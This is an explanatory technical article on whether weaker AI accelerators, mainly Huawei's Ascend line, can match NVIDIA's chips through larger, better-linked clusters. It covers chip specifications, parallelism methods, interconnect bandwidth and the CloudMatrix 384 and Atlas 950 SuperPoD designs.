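# Making up for weaker AI chips with larger, better-connected clusters: how much compute it recovers

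## What does it mean to make up for a weaker chip?

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators at once, so a developer who cannot get the strongest chips can instead connect a larger number of weaker ones and run them as a single system.

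Huawei has openly adopted this strategy because US export controls keep it from using the most advanced chip factories. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, its rotating chairman, Xu (2025), expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time and proposed meeting the demand for computing with very large groups of linked chips. A chip can be weak in arithmetic, memory or its links to other chips. Adding chips makes up for some of these weaknesses better than others, so the amount of compute recovered depends on which ones the chips have.

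### What an accelerator does

Most of an accelerator's work is multiplying matrices, which takes many multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Current chips reach the petaFLOP/s range. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, or a thousand teraFLOP/s. The rate depends on the number format, so a FLOP/s figure means little without it. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers let the same silicon do more operations per second, but less precisely.

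Peak compute is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. In practice they wait a good deal. The data come from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. (A "chip" here means the whole package, even where it holds two logic dies, as NVIDIA's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 910C both do.)

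Memory bandwidth, the speed at which HBM delivers data, matters most when a trained model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. A BF16 weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a single user's request requires about one FLOP per byte read. NVIDIA's H200 can do 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and read 4.8 terabytes per second, or about 206 FLOP per byte. With one request at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together lets the chip use each weight it reads for many requests, but it takes roughly 200 simultaneous requests to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, even before counting the memory traffic that each user's own conversation adds.

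Arithmetic is more often the limit in training and in prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, because both process many tokens at once and reuse each weight many times. Xu explained that Huawei packages its Ascend 950 die in two versions for this reason. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its response one token at a time.

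Memory capacity is a simpler limit. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone requires eight of them. Training needs several times more memory for the quantities it updates.

Any large model therefore has to be split across chips, and the chips have to exchange results. A typical exchange in training is the all-reduce, which gives every chip the sum of all the chips' values. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but this adds traffic because those sub-networks usually sit on different chips.

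Two tiers of links connect the chips in a cluster. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one chip, and a slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts each chip's rate for traffic leaving the rack at 100 gigabytes per second. The Chinese industry calls a large scale-up domain a supernode, and Huawei sells its own under the name SuperPoD.

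### Three ways for a chip to be weak

The Ascend line is weak because of how it is made. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC, the Chinese foundry Huawei increasingly relies on, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process, compared with 224 million on the Taiwanese process used for NVIDIA's newest chips. This disadvantage affects almost everything the logic dies do. Huawei also has trouble getting good HBM.

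NVIDIA weakened the other chips, the H800 and later the H20, so that it could sell them in China under successive US export rules. The H800 matches the arithmetic speed of the H100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2022, but has less than half its link speed. The H20 kept fast memory and fast links but lost most of the H100's arithmetic speed.

| Chip | Where it is weak | BF16 peak, dense (PFLOP/s) | FP8 peak, dense (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up link, one way (TB/s) |
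|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | manufacturing process | 0.78 | no FP8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| Ascend 950DT, top version | manufacturing process | 0.55 | 1.03 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960DT, planned for 2027 | manufacturing process | about 1 (inferred) | 2.0 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| NVIDIA H20 | arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.30 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| NVIDIA H800 | links | 0.99 | 1.98 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.20 |
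| NVIDIA H200 | – | 0.99 | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| NVIDIA B200 | – | 2.25 | 4.5 | 180 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | – | 4.0 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 | 1.5 |

The BF16 column gives the fairest comparison because every chip with a published figure supports BF16. The H20 and H800 rows use commonly reported values, which are less well documented than the rest. Huawei has announced only FP8 and FP4 rates for the 960DT, so its BF16 entry assumes the chip keeps the 950 series' two-to-one ratio of FP8 to BF16.

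The newer 950DT is slower than the 910C in BF16. Huawei shrank the logic from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400, probably because smaller dies have fewer manufacturing defects, as Epoch AI suggests. The 950DT adds support for FP8, which the 910C lacks, and has faster memory and links. Rubin's peak is about seven times the 950DT's in BF16 and about 17 times in FP8, so its advantage is larger for developers who can train in FP8.

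The table shows the top version of the 950DT, but the systems on Huawei's product pages fall short of it. Lockwood, who keeps public reference notes on AI hardware, relays from a Huawei white paper that the chip comes with 36, 32 or 28 working cores and with 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* lists 31.1 petaFLOP/s in BF16 for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 0.49 per chip. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server* lists 3.4 petaFLOP/s for eight chips, or 0.43 per chip, which is about a fifth less than the table shows. Both systems have 96 gigabytes of memory per chip.

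### Dense and sparse figures

Many published comparisons of these chips are wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA's chips can skip part of the work when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, and the company has often advertised the doubled rate. Large training runs seldom use this feature, called sparsity, so the relevant figure is the dense rate, which excludes it. NVIDIA notes in a footnote to its H100 data sheet that the figures are half as high without sparsity.

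NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s in FP8, which is a sparse figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the dense rate as 1,979. Press tables tend to omit the footnote that marks a figure as sparse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares 4 petaFLOP/s for the H200 with 2 for Huawei's planned 960DT, and concludes that the 960DT will fall well behind a chip from 2023. On a like-for-like basis, the 960DT would match the H200's arithmetic rate and have twice the memory and bandwidth, though it would arrive more than three years later.

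The same press table compares a sparse 10 petaFLOP/s for NVIDIA's B300 with a dense 17.5 for Rubin, which makes the gain between the two generations look half as large as it is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense 4.5 for the B200 and a sparse 10 for the B300, which would suggest that FP8 speed had more than doubled. But NVIDIA lists the same FP8 speed for eight-chip boards of either model, 72 petaFLOP/s with sparsity.

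The maker's documents usually show whether a figure is sparse or dense. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 72 petaFLOP/s sparse and 36 dense in FP8 for a server of eight chips, which gives the dense 4.5 per chip in the table. NVIDIA's page for Rubin uses both conventions, labeling the FP4 inference rate as sparse and the training rates as dense. A chip's actual speed also varies somewhat between systems. The B200 reaches 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16 on an eight-chip board and 2.5 in the NVL72 rack. Link speeds need similar care because both NVIDIA and Huawei advertise the sum of both directions.

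### Effective compute

The work that a cluster gets done is a product of five quantities:

effective compute = number of chips × peak compute per chip × utilisation × availability × time

Utilisation, short for model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of peak compute used for arithmetic the model requires. It falls when chips wait for data or repeat arithmetic, such as when they recompute values to save memory. Availability is the share of calendar time in which the cluster makes progress that no later failure wipes out. The result is a number of FLOP, the same unit used to measure training runs. A frontier training run is one near the largest of its time.

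Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one scale-up domain, illustrates the identity. Its natural competitor is the NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips.

- CloudMatrix 384: 384 chips × 0.78 petaFLOP/s = 300 petaFLOP/s
- NVL72: 72 chips × 2.5 petaFLOP/s = 180 petaFLOP/s

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the peak performance of a Blackwell, but CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips as the NVL72, so its total peak performance is 1.7 times higher. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the same totals. At equal availability, CloudMatrix does more useful work than the NVL72 as long as its utilisation stays above 60% of the NVL72's. Suppose, for illustration, that the Huawei system ran at 30% utilisation and the NVIDIA system at 40%, both with 90% availability. In 30 days the first would complete about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the second about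 1.7 × 10^23.

Of the terms in the identity, link speed affects only utilisation. Faster links cut the time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data from other chips, but they don't add chips or raise any chip's peak. For example, the H800 has the same peak as the H100 but slower links, so a cluster of H800s loses compute to those links only through lower utilisation. Engineers can recover much of that loss if they can arrange for the data to travel while the chips are busy with other arithmetic.

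Such engineering cannot bring an H20 level with an H200. Even at 100% utilisation, an H20 would deliver 148 teraFLOP/s in BF16, which an H200 matches at 15% utilisation. Only more H20s can close the gap, and at equal utilisation it takes nearly seven to match each H200.

Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a cluster that runs at 30% could gain at most a factor of 3.3 from flawless links and software. If 50% is the best that anyone can realistically reach, the most it could gain is a factor of 1.7. Neither is enough to close the seven-fold gap in BF16 between a 950DT and a Rubin, and the rest has to come from more chips. The owner of the stronger chips can improve utilisation too, so engineering narrows the gap only to the extent that the weaker cluster improves more.

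The benefit of adding chips depends partly on how well they are connected. Utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows because more chips have more data to exchange, and availability falls because more parts can break. Better links slow the fall in utilisation, which makes it worthwhile to add chips that would otherwise sit waiting. The added compute still comes from the chips, which someone has to manufacture and power.

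### Yardsticks of recovery

Whether a developer has made up for weaker chips depends on whether compute is measured per system or per watt. CloudMatrix 384 has 1.7 times the peak compute of an NVL72, so it more than makes up for its weaker chips per system. But Patel and colleagues estimated that it draws 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much per unit of compute, so it does not make up for them per watt.

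Where factory output is scarce, compute per die manufactured is the least favorable measure of the CloudMatrix approach. CloudMatrix's 384 packages contain 768 large logic dies, each contributing about 0.39 petaFLOP/s in BF16, compared with 1.25 for each of the 144 NVIDIA dies in the NVL72. Linking the chips does not change the compute per die.

For a whole company or country, the relevant measure is total compute, which depends on how many chips its factories can produce. A developer with enough chips could own systems that each outperform an NVL72 while the wider industry remained far behind in total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of NVIDIA's number, and that their combined peak compute will be less than 4% of what NVIDIA ships.

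## How do thousands of chips share one training run?

Training a language model means repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and adjusts the model's weights slightly. All the chips work on the same step and need consistent weights before the next one begins, so they have to exchange numbers throughout.

### One training step

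A step has three stages. In the forward pass, the model works through the batch one layer at a time and predicts the next token at every position. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the model's errors. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

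For each token, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass: one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients of the activations, which the earlier layers need. That adds 4 FLOP, so

FLOP per step ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens in the batch

The parameters are the model's weights, and in a dense model all of them are active for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the experts that a token passes through count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Training on a token therefore takes about 220 billion FLOP, compared with 4.1 trillion in a dense model of the same size. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons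 between tokens in the attention layers, which take little arithmetic unless the texts are very long.

Developers can divide this work among chips in four ways: by the tokens in the batch, by the width of the layers, by the depth of the model, and by its experts. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that these are the only ways. Large runs combine several of them, partly to fit the model into memory. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains that developers can often trade computation, communication and memory against one another. For example, chips can save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass.

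### Data parallelism

Data parallelism splits each batch of tokens among workers, each of which may be one chip or a group of chips. Every worker holds a full copy of the model. The workers don't need to communicate during the forward pass, but by the end of the backward pass each has gradients based only on its own tokens. Once per step, an all-reduce sums these gradients over the whole batch and gives every worker the result, which it needs to update its weights.

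Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out the minimum cost of an all-reduce by counting messages. Suppose that N chips hold one number each and that all of them need the total. If each message carries the sum collected so far, it takes at least N − 1 messages before any chip can have the full total. The other N − 1 chips then need at least one more message each. That makes 2(N − 1) messages, so on average

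words received per chip = 2(N − 1)/N for each word all-reduced

where a word is one stored number. This comes to 1 for two chips, 1.75 for eight and 1.998 for a thousand, so the traffic per chip hardly grows once the group is large. Chips can reach the minimum by splitting the exchange into two halves. First, each chip collects the totals for its own share of the numbers (a reduce-scatter), and then it sends those totals to all the others (an all-gather). Network switches that do the adding themselves can cut the traffic roughly in half.

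A model has one gradient per parameter, so each data-parallel worker receives about two words per parameter per step, no matter how many tokens it processes. Much of this exchange can take place while the chips are computing. The backward pass produces the last layer's gradients first, and these can travel while the chips work on the earlier layers. If the exchange takes less time than the backward pass, it adds almost nothing to the length of the step. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online book from Google DeepMind, turns this into a condition for BF16 training:

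tokens per chip > chip's FLOP/s ÷ link speed in bytes per second

On Google's TPU v5p, each chip needs at least 2,550 tokens per step if the exchange uses one of the chip's three sets of links, or 850 if it uses all three.

Adding chips makes this condition harder to meet. If the batch stays the same size, each chip processes fewer tokens, so it has less arithmetic to overlap with the same amount of traffic. Developers can use a larger batch, but only up to a point, since very large batches make training less efficient. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) warns that increasing the batch size eventually affects the model's quality.

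Memory is a more immediate obstacle. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each parameter takes about ten bytes, not counting activations, so a chip with 96 gigabytes can hold a model of at most about nine billion parameters. Fully sharded data parallelism divides the weights and the optimizer's data among the workers, so that larger models fit. Each chip fetches a layer's weights just before it needs them and then deletes them. Traffic rises from two words per parameter to three, but the extra word travels during the forward pass, when the links would otherwise be idle.

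Full sharding on its own scales badly if the batch cannot grow. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, timed it on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch. When they went from 384 of NVIDIA's A100 chips to 1,536, each chip's speed fell from 144 to 44 teraFLOP/s, so four times as many chips cut the estimated training time only from 90 days to 74. When they combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism instead, each chip's speed fell only from 153 to 141 teraFLOP/s, and the estimated training time dropped from 84 days to 23. A developer who plans to make up for weaker chips by using more of them therefore needs the other methods too.

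### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the layers themselves. Each chip in a group holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer's result for the same tokens. The chips then have to add up their partial results, which takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. Narayanan and colleagues put the traffic at

words per chip per layer = 8 × tokens × layer width × (t − 1)/t

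for a group of t chips. The 8 comes from four all-reduces at about two words each. The chips exchange activations here instead of weights, so the traffic grows with the number of tokens.

These exchanges are hard to overlap with computation because the next multiplication usually needs their result. Engineers can split a multiplication into pieces and send one piece while the chips compute the next. *Sharding on TPUs*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library MaxText, describes this as challenging for the scheduling software because the computation and communication depend on each other.

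Even with perfect overlap, the links limit the size of the group. A larger group gives each chip less arithmetic per layer, while the activations that each chip has to receive stay about the same size. How To Scale Your Model gives the condition

t < width of the layer's inner matrix × link speed ÷ chip's FLOP/s

which allows groups of eight to 16 chips for most models on the TPU v5p. The batch size doesn't appear in it, so larger batches don't help. The chip's speed does appear, and here a weaker chip has an advantage: with the same links and half the arithmetic speed, the group could have twice as many chips before communication became the bottleneck.

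Because of this traffic, tensor parallelism usually stays inside a scale-up domain. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using it within a server, which then held eight chips, and using pipeline parallelism to divide the model between servers. In their tests, a poor combination of the two could halve the training speed, even with fast links between servers.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth into stages. The first group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and each group is one stage. A stage sends its activations to the next stage in the forward pass and sends gradients to the previous one in the backward pass. Each message goes to one neighbour and is only the size of one layer's output, so pipeline parallelism works well over slower links. Narayanan and colleagues timed a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips,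 split into 64 stages. Traffic between stages used about 0.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth between the two halves of the network, compared with 13 for the data-parallel exchange.

The main cost is idle time. The second stage cannot start until the first has finished, and if the whole batch moved through the pipeline at once, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut each worker's share of the batch into microbatches. Once the first stage has finished one microbatch, it starts on the next while the second stage works on the first. The later stages still wait at the beginning of the step, and the early stages wait for gradients to come back. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. For p stages and m microbatches,

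idle share of the step = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight microbatches, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 microbatches, it is 10%.

Cutting the batch into smaller microbatches eventually slows the arithmetic, since chips are inefficient at small matrix multiplications. Another remedy, interleaving, gives each stage several separate blocks of layers instead of one continuous run, so the later stages get their first work sooner. With v blocks per stage, the m in the formula becomes v × m, but traffic between stages also rises by a factor of about v. A newer schedule, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph credit to Qi and colleagues, removes the bubble almost entirely. Earlier stages only need the gradients of the activations, so a stage can send those back at once and compute the gradients of its weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. This schedule uses about twice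 as much memory as interleaving.

Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% of the A100's peak on the trillion-parameter model by combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. That figure includes the work of recomputing activations to save memory. Utilisation as defined here excludes that work and is about 39%.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small part of the model called the router selects a few experts for each token. The chip holding the token sends the token's activations to the chips with those experts (the dispatch). Those chips run the experts and return the results to be combined. The router can send any token to any expert, and its choices vary by token and layer. This requires an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip in the group may have to exchange data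 with every other chip, in a pattern that isn't known in advance.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives its volume as

words sent per chip = tokens on the chip × experts per token × layer width × (E − 1)/E

for a group of E chips. The return trip doubles this amount, and the backward pass doubles it again. The volume adds up quickly because it recurs in every such layer. Lockwood's note *expert parallelism* works through a DeepSeek-type model in which each chip sends out about 32,600 sets of activations per layer, at 14 kilobytes each. That comes to 468 megabytes in each direction. Over 58 layers, each chip has 54 gigabytes of traffic in the forward pass and another 54 in the backward pass.

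Each token also needs less arithmetic, so less of this traffic can be sent while the chips are computing. NVIDIA's engineers found that without optimization, all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Uneven loads also cause delays, which faster links wouldn't fix. In an example from MaxText, one expert gets three times as many tokens as each of the others. If it has a chip to itself, all the other chips wait and the layer takes about three times as long. If each chip holds four experts, the layer takes only 1.5 times as long.

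DeepSeek faced these problems on 2,048 H800s, the NVIDIA chips with weakened links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), computation and communication took about equally long, so doing them in turn would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time. Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another. While one microbatch's tokens travel between chips, the chips compute on the other. The report describes the all-to-all traffic as fully hidden behind computation.

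The engineers also reduced traffic over the slower network between servers. Each server had eight chips, and each chip had 160 gigabytes per second of bandwidth inside the server and 50 between servers. The router could pick experts on at most four servers for each token. The token's activations were sent once to each of those servers, where the faster internal links delivered them to the right chips. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing activations in FP8, which is half the size of BF16, and saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism.

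Moving data while the chips computed still used some of their capacity. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to move data, which left fewer for arithmetic. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the parameters in memory. The method recovered much of the performance that would have been lost to the slower links, but it required a model, a router and low-level software designed for one particular cluster.

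### Two clusters with the same peak compute

Two clusters can have the same peak of 3.2 exaFLOP/s (3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s) in BF16 with different numbers of chips. One has 4,000 chips at 800 teraFLOP/s each, close to Huawei's Ascend 910C. The other has 1,280 chips at 2,500 teraFLOP/s each, the speed of a Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's NVL72. If both train a dense model of 100 billion parameters with 8 million tokens per step, at 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a step takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, either cluster does 1.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finishes the step in 3.75 seconds.

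The model needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights and optimizer data, so no single chip can hold a full copy. The example assumes that both clusters spread each copy over 16 chips, in two pipeline stages of eight chips with tensor parallelism within each stage. The 4,000-chip cluster then holds 250 copies, and the 1,280-chip cluster holds 80. Each copy receives about two gradient values per parameter, or 400 gigabytes in BF16, split among its 16 chips. To calculate the tensor traffic, the example also assumes 80 layers with a width of 10,240, which gives about 100 billion parameters.

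| | 4,000 weaker chips | 1,280 stronger chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip (BF16, dense) | 800 TFLOP/s | 2,500 TFLOP/s |
| Step time at 40% utilisation | 3.75 s | 3.75 s |
| Tokens per copy of the model | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Gradient traffic per chip, per step | 25 GB | 25 GB |
| Average link speed for gradients | 7 GB/s | 7 GB/s |
| Gradient traffic, whole cluster | 100 TB | 32 TB |
| Tensor traffic per chip, per step | 184 GB | 573 GB |
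| Average link speed for tensor traffic | 49 GB/s | 153 GB/s |
| Tensor traffic, whole cluster | 734 TB | 734 TB |

The 910C needs less than a third of the link speed that the Blackwell needs for tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links. It processes fewer tokens per second, so it has fewer activations to exchange. The speeds in the table are averages over the whole step, and real links have to be faster because the chips mostly wait for this traffic. The scale-up links run at up to 390 gigabytes per second on the 910C and 900 on the Blackwell. At those speeds, the tensor exchanges would take 0.47 seconds of the step on the 910C and 0.64 on the Blackwell if none of them overlapped with computation. The 910C's links are slower than the Blackwell's, but they are faster relative to the chip's computing speed.

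This problem has become harder with recent NVIDIA chips because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their link speed. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) compares the A100 of 2020 with the B200 of 2024. BF16 speed rose by a factor of 7.2, while the links inside a server became only three times as fast and those between servers only twice as fast.

Unlike tensor traffic, gradient traffic requires the same average link speed per chip in both clusters. The weaker cluster divides the same batch among more chips, so each chip processes fewer tokens and finishes its backward pass in the same 3.75 seconds. If each weaker chip processed as many tokens per step as a stronger one, its backward pass would take longer and it could use slower links. Because the weaker cluster has three times as many chips to connect, its gradient traffic is 100 terabytes per step instead of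 32. Including tensor traffic, it moves about 9% more data, and most of the increase falls on the scale-out network, which usually carries the gradients.

The developer could reduce the gradient traffic by spreading each copy over 40 of the weaker chips, in five pipeline stages. That would leave 100 copies and cut the cluster's gradient traffic to 40 terabytes. But the longer pipeline would leave the chips idle for more of the step. With microbatches of 4,000 tokens and the simplest schedule, this idle share, or bubble, would rise from 11% to 17%, compared with 4% in the stronger cluster. Interleaving with four blocks per stage would cut the bubble from 17% to about 5%, but would roughly quadruple the traffic between stages.

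## What does a larger group of tightly linked chips add?

The eight-chip tensor groups in the last example depend on fast links, which only connect chips within the same scale-up domain. The links inside an NVL72 rack, for example, are about nine times as fast as those leaving it, so tensor and expert parallelism slow down sharply when they extend beyond the rack. Huawei enlarges the domain from the eight chips of a server to hundreds or thousands.

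### Why the edge matters

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculated how fast the links have to be. One example is Llama 3.1, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. When eight chips split each layer and process 8,192 tokens, the activations take up 268 megabytes in BF16, and each chip has to send about 470 megabytes for every all-reduce. Sending that much takes 1 millisecond at 470 gigabytes per second, but 4.7 milliseconds at 100 gigabytes per second, the rate of a current high-end port on a scale-out network.

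Llama 3.1 has 126 layers with about 3.2 billion weights each, so the forward pass through one layer takes about 6.6 teraFLOP per chip. An H100 running at its peak would need 6.7 milliseconds to do this. Each layer also needs two all-reduces, which together would take 2.1 milliseconds over the H100's scale-up links, at 450 gigabytes per second. Across the edge of the scale-up domain, at 100 gigabytes per second, they would take 9.4 milliseconds, longer than the computation itself. If the all-reduces did not overlap with computation at all, utilisation could reach at most 76% inside the domain and 41% across its edge.

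Expert parallelism needs similar speeds. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a chip running DeepSeek-V3 sends each of 512 tokens to eight experts on other chips and gets the results back. This moves 117 megabytes, so finishing within a millisecond takes at least 117 gigabytes per second. They estimate that the two methods need roughly 100 to 500 gigabytes per second per chip. A scale-out port rarely delivers even 100, because several chips may share it and their traffic competes with other traffic at each stage of switches.

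Communication delay matters too, mainly when a model generates text. The messages are then tiny, but Llama 3.1 requires about 250 exchanges per token. If a token should take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each exchange can take only 4 to 10 microseconds.

The other methods work well over slow links, so a domain only has to be large enough for the tensor and expert groups. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the traffic in one of Huawei's own mixture-of-experts models, with two trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, a related method that splits long texts among chips, made up 97% of the traffic. Data parallelism made up 1.3% and pipeline parallelism 0.1%. These shares depend heavily on the model. Expert parallelism was only 1.5% of the traffic in Huawei's example, but it was the main communication burden for DeepSeek,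 which avoided tensor parallelism.

### How CloudMatrix 384 is wired

CloudMatrix 384 consists of 48 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each. The servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold only switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Unified Bus, Huawei's network for joining the servers. It has two tiers of switches. In the first tier, each server has seven switch chips on its board, and each of those has 16 uplinks to 16 different switch chips in the switch racks. The second tier therefore has 7 × 16 = 112 switch chips.

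A second-tier switch chip has 48 ports, and the 48 servers use all of them. This is probably why the system has only 384 AI chips. Connecting more AI chips at full speed would require switches with more ports or a third tier of switches.

The uplinks can carry as much traffic as a server's chips can send, so the servers don't compete for them. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and that crossing between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay. A chip can also directly read and write the memory of any other chip in the system, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). A separate scale-out network connects CloudMatrix systems to each other.

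All the cabling is optical. Patel and colleagues estimate that there are 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, mostly in the scale-up network. This fits the published layout, which has 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links between the two tiers, each running at a little over 200 gigabits per second. If each 400-gigabit module serves one end of two links, the scale-up network needs 5,376 modules, and the rest would be for the scale-out network.

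| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the domain | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Cables between chips | optical | copper |
| Tiers of switches | 2 | 1 |
| Peak compute (BF16, dense) | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
| Scale-up link per chip, one way | 0.39 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Scale-up links, whole domain, one way | 150 TB/s | 65 TB/s |

Each of Huawei's chips has less than half the link speed of a Blackwell, but the whole system has 2.3 times the total link speed of the NVL72. Patel and colleagues also report that it has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

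Zuo and colleagues measured how fast these links carry expert-parallel traffic, both when sending tokens to the experts (the dispatch) and when returning the results (the combine). They compared this with DeepSeek's software on H800s, which sends the same traffic over the scale-out network. In groups of 256, each Ascend die reached 54 gigabytes per second in the dispatch and 103 in the combine, while each H800 reached 39 and 40. A 910C has two dies, so the advantage per chip is about twice as large.

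Huawei's software left much of the link speed unused. Each die is rated to send about 195 gigabytes per second, but it reached 28% of that in the dispatch and 53% in the combine. The H800s reached about 80% of their rated speed. Going from eight dies to 256 also cut the dispatch speed by a quarter, which Zuo and colleagues describe as a bottleneck in the current software.

These are the developer's own measurements, made with engineers from SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models. They show that a wide scale-up domain beats a scale-out network for this exchange, but they don't include the NVL72. No outside group appears to have published its own tests of CloudMatrix's bandwidth or delay. Even Xu and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei, list the production use of the Unified Bus as "vendor-reported".

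### Copper and optical links

NVIDIA connects the NVL72's chips with copper, which needs no lasers and rarely fails but works only over short distances. In Liao and colleagues' plans, plain copper cables reach about a metre, cables with built-in electronics reach about ten metres, and longer links are optical.

In 2022, NVIDIA announced Ranger, a system that would have joined 256 H100s into one tightly linked group through optical modules and two tiers of switches, but it never put Ranger into production. Patel and colleagues explain that the optical modules and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

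Huawei had less choice about using optical links. Matching the peak compute of one NVL72 takes 231 Ascend 910Cs, which would fill more than seven racks at CloudMatrix's density of 32 chips per rack. Plain copper cables cannot span that distance. A developer with weaker chips therefore needs optical links just to put the same amount of compute into one domain, and those links use more electricity and break down more often than copper.

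NVIDIA is returning to two tiers of switches. Xu and colleagues list an announced system, the NVL576, that will use them to connect Rubin Ultra chips.

Huawei's engineers have looked for ways to use fewer optical parts. Liao and colleagues' UB-Mesh, a design for up to about 8,000 chips, replaces most of the switches with direct cables. Each chip links to every other chip on its board, the boards in a rack connect to one another in the same way, and the pattern continues across rows of racks. Chips that are close together get the fastest links because they exchange the most data. About 87% of the cables are plain copper.

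In Huawei's own evaluation, UB-Mesh needs 93% fewer optical modules than a fully switched network and slows training by at most 7%. However, Xu and colleagues point out that a direct cable serves only the two chips at its ends, so it sits idle whenever they have nothing to exchange. Switches can give that bandwidth to other pairs of chips.

### The supernodes of 2026

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is about as large as UB-Mesh was meant to become. Techzine reports that the SuperPoD has 8,192 chips in 128 compute cabinets, with another 32 cabinets for communication, and takes up about 1,000 square metres.

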